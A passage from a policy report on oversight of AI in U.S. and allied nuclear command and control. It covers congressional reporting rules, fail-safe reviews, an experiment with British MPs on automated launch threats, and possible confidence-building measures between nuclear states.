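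GAO's 1981 report on NORAD, which blamed weak software checks as well as a faulty chip, shows what this access can achieve. The test office could do similar work before a system enters service. Liang reports that the Senate committee's defence bill would require the office to ensure that AI systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". A third of the current budget seems unlikely to pay for that.

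Congress has the most leverage because it controls the money. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 through 2034. Lawmakers can withhold funds when officials are slow to report. The 2025 defence act required annual briefings on how the government was carrying out the recommendations of the Strategic Posture Commission, an independent panel. According to the Congressional Research Service, negotiators on the following year's act proposed limiting some Pentagon funding until the first briefing was complete.

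Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Pentagon must also notify the congressional defence committees and wait a year before changing the command network in a way that gives national leaders less warning of a missile attack. If a new procedure held every alert for 90 seconds while an analyst checked it, leaders would get 90 seconds less warning, so the Pentagon would probably have to give a year's notice. Sending each alert immediately, labelled "not reviewed", would avoid this requirement. The rule would not cover new software that gave the same amount of warning but raised more false alarms.

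A council of senior officials must also decide each year whether the warning system meets military requirements for availability, survivability and endurance, but it does not have to assess the system's accuracy. If the system doesn't meet those requirements, the Pentagon must explain why to Congress.

Until December 2022, the defense secretary had to tell Congress within 14 days about any "anomaly" in NC3, which the law defined as any "unplanned, irregular, or abnormal event". A false alarm or an unexplained change in a model's output would have qualified. Congress removed that clause, though it may have put a similar duty elsewhere in the law. Chapter 24 of the U.S. Code still requires an assessment of the command system in every even-numbered year, but the assessors include an insider, the commander of STRATCOM.

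Warhead factories and laboratories have a permanent outside adviser, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* describes it as an independent agency that advises the Energy Department on safety and security at its defence sites. A similar board for NC3 could follow a warning model through several updates, which a temporary commission cannot do.

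### Section 1061

When the Pentagon waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, the defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days. This duty comes from Section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. According to the text in AGORA, the notice must explain the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary can add a classified annex.

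The section also adds legal reviews to the annual reports that Congress receives on lethal autonomous weapons. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that this gives lawmakers some view of the Pentagon's legal analysis. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes an earlier act that requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. Congress should therefore hear about the rewrite that NSPM-11 ordered soon after the Pentagon adopts it, even if the public does not.

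These duties have gaps. Congress may learn of a waiver a month after it was issued. Section 1061 also covers any successor to the directive, but if a successor required fewer reviews, the Pentagon would have fewer to waive and fewer notices to send. More importantly for NC3, the directive exempts non-weapon systems, so the Pentagon could field a missile-warning model without a waiver, and Congress would get no notice.

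Section 1533 of the same act looks more promising, because it requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems with highly consequential uses might have fewer users. A model used only by the officers in a missile-warning centre could easily have fewer than 500.

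Kraus doubts that the Pentagon will apply such provisions as cautiously as Congress wrote them. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it created a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows AI down. The board cannot repeal a statute, which is a good reason to put reporting duties into law.

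### Britain and France

Less is public about outside checks in Britain and France. The British National Audit Office and parliamentary committees examine the cost and progress of the nuclear programme, while the regulator for military nuclear safety is part of the defence ministry. The French parliament votes on the budget and holds some hearings in private. A senior French officer, the inspector of nuclear armaments, checks the government's control over the weapons. Neither country seems to have a public equivalent of section 1061, and it is unclear whether any of these bodies examines warning or planning software.

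### What became of the fail-safe reviews?

Most of these bodies look at one programme, budget or weapon at a time. A fail-safe review covers the nuclear weapon systems as a whole and looks for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered the first American review of this kind in the early 1990s, with strong support from Senator Sam Nunn. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes how the review worked. Three working groups covered security, technology and risk reduction. Five study groups contributed to their work, including one that assessed the command-and-control system. To stay independent, the reviewers heard from experts outside government, used red teams to challenge their work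 and took account of dissenting views.

A surety group checks whether a weapon meets existing standards, but Kirkpatrick's committee could also consider safeguards that no standard required. It examined coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea and devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. NTI finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon acted on the idea of coded locks and finished adding them to missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. Until then, a submarine's crew was physically able to launch its missiles without a code from outside.

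The rest of the committee's influence is much harder to establish, and large parts of its report are still secret. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits the committee with more than 50 steps to prevent mistaken or unauthorised use. But NTI finds little public information about what the committee recommended for the command network or whether anyone built the destruct devices. One public statement indicates that the Pentagon clarified its procedures for emergency action messages, which carry nuclear orders. At least four of the committee's ideas for reducing risk also appear in a Pentagon paper from November 1991, when the committee was still working, so the committee may not have originated them.

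Congress ordered another independent review, similar to Kirkpatrick's, in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. The Biden administration's posture review, which Andreasen quotes, put NC3 and the missile-warning system within the new review's scope, so it was supposed to cover the satellites and software that surety audits of weapons mostly leave out. According to NTI, the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing.

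No public version of the findings seems to exist. People without clearances can't tell whether the reviewers examined AI, what they recommended, or whether the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, acted on any of it. Keeping the vulnerabilities secret is reasonable, but the Pentagon could publish the reviewers' questions, the number of recommendations and how many it has carried out, with little risk of helping an enemy.

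NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams (September 2026), calls for reviews that cover AI in every nuclear-armed state. Williams argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that AI undermines, for example that engineers can test a technology adequately and that it will behave largely as designed. She adds that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. She wants more attention to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, because these influence how leaders interpret a warning.

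The case for a wider scope is strong. The head of STRATCOM said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Timing is a harder problem, because the two American reviews were about 30 years apart and a supplier may replace a model several times in one year. Andreasen wants presidents to hold the reviews regularly, but a review of AI would soon be out of date unless it produced something officials could keep using, such as an inventory of automated steps and a rule for which changes require a new review.

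### Why each state can do one alone

A country benefits from a fail-safe review even if no rival conducts one. If Pakistan found and fixed a fault that could launch one of its missiles by accident, both Pakistan and India would be safer. Nobody has to negotiate a treaty or verify compliance, which is a considerable advantage now that New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, has expired. NTI has held workshops on such reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

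The lack of verification is also the main weakness. A government could hold a superficial review and announce that it had found no problems. Independent reviewers may be hard to find in a country where criticising the leadership is dangerous.

### Can a state prove that people are in control?

Under New START, inspectors could visit bases and count missiles, and satellites could watch the silos. Software is much harder to inspect. A government could show inspectors one version of a program and install another after they left. Inspectors who saw officers at a launch console could not rule out an automatic path that bypassed them. A government could publish a cryptographic hash of its certified model, which would commit it to one file without revealing the contents, but the hash would not prove that the warning centre was running that file.

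Openness could also be dangerous. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz think states are highly unlikely to share source code because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

### The experiment with British MPs and citizens

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader could try to make the threat believable by handing the decision to a computer that will launch regardless of the consequences. The usual comparison is a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one visibly throws away the steering wheel.

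Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested the idea in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin controlled the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

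| Participants | Design | Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked | Support for attacking anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | Each read one version | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower; 20% strongly opposed it, compared with 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Each read one version, with less emphasis on who had the final say | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant |
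| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | Each read both versions, in random order | About 39% either way | About 9 points lower with automation |

An earlier draft, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), reports about 400 people in each group of the first survey, so its result is fairly solid. The citizens in that survey also rated the risk of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 points higher with automation. The politicians' ratings of that risk did not differ significantly.

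The MPs' answers don't fit the theory well. Automation was supposed to make people back down by convincing them that Russia would carry out its threat. The MPs backed down more often when a computer was in charge, but they didn't find the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less certain of their estimates in that case, or thought voters would more readily accept a retreat from a machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. The sample was also small, and the MPs could compare the two versions directly.

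Participants in the scenario also learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on. This removed the hardest problem for anyone making such a threat, which is convincing others that the system is on. A real government would probably be less sure, so the threat might well have a smaller effect on it.

Still, if automated threats have some effect, a state has a reason to claim automation it doesn't have, because it could frighten an opponent without risking a malfunction. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a leader caught bluffing would find it harder to convince anyone later.

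A state might also hide automation it has. Disclosure could contradict its public promises, alarm its allies and tell hackers what to look for. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, even though a threat deters only an enemy who knows about it. One explanation is that the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who could wait out a doubtful warning if they knew retaliation was guaranteed. Neither that secrecy nor Russia's later confirmation that Perimeter exists is good evidence of how much of the system is automatic.

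### What states could still exchange

Governments have reasons to lie, so the best exchanges remain useful even when the other side is not fully honest. Declarations of human control do poorly by this standard. Schwartz and Horowitz nevertheless favour a binding agreement against automated launch, written into each country's own law. They accept that it might be impossible to verify, but argue that breaking it would have worse consequences for a government than breaking an informal promise. The agreement would also discourage bluffing, since a government that boasted of an automatic launch system would be admitting a violation. But a ban on automated launch would not cover warning software. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements need to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

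Outside checks require shared definitions, and Russia rejects "traceability" and "explainability" as undefined. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia also wants to keep other terms, including "predictability" and "reliability", out of international agreements. Negotiators could replace the abstract words with a description of the practice, such as a requirement that an officer be able to see which sensors produced an alert. Kirkpatrick's committee had already suggested a common lexicon of command-and-control terms with Russia, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. A state that disliked the substance of an agreement could still delay it by arguing about wording.

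Exchanging audit methods looks more promising. American and Chinese engineers could compare ways of testing whether two warning tools share the same errors, or whether operators notice a planted mistake, without revealing their own results. A country that learned a better test could use it at home even if the other did not. The exchange would not prove what systems either country runs, and some methods would be too sensitive to share because they would reveal which failures a country worries about most.

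A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a close precedent for incident notification in NC3. Each country promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. States could extend this promise to software faults that cause visible military activity, such as bombers starting their engines after a false alarm. The other side might suspect a trick, so it would help if the message included something it could check, such as an order for the aircraft to shut down.

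Governments may also be slow to admit a mistake. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it publicly. Joint exercises could make a quick call more likely by letting duty officers practice reporting false alarms and judging the other side's reports. The exercises could use an invented warning system so that neither side had to reveal its own.
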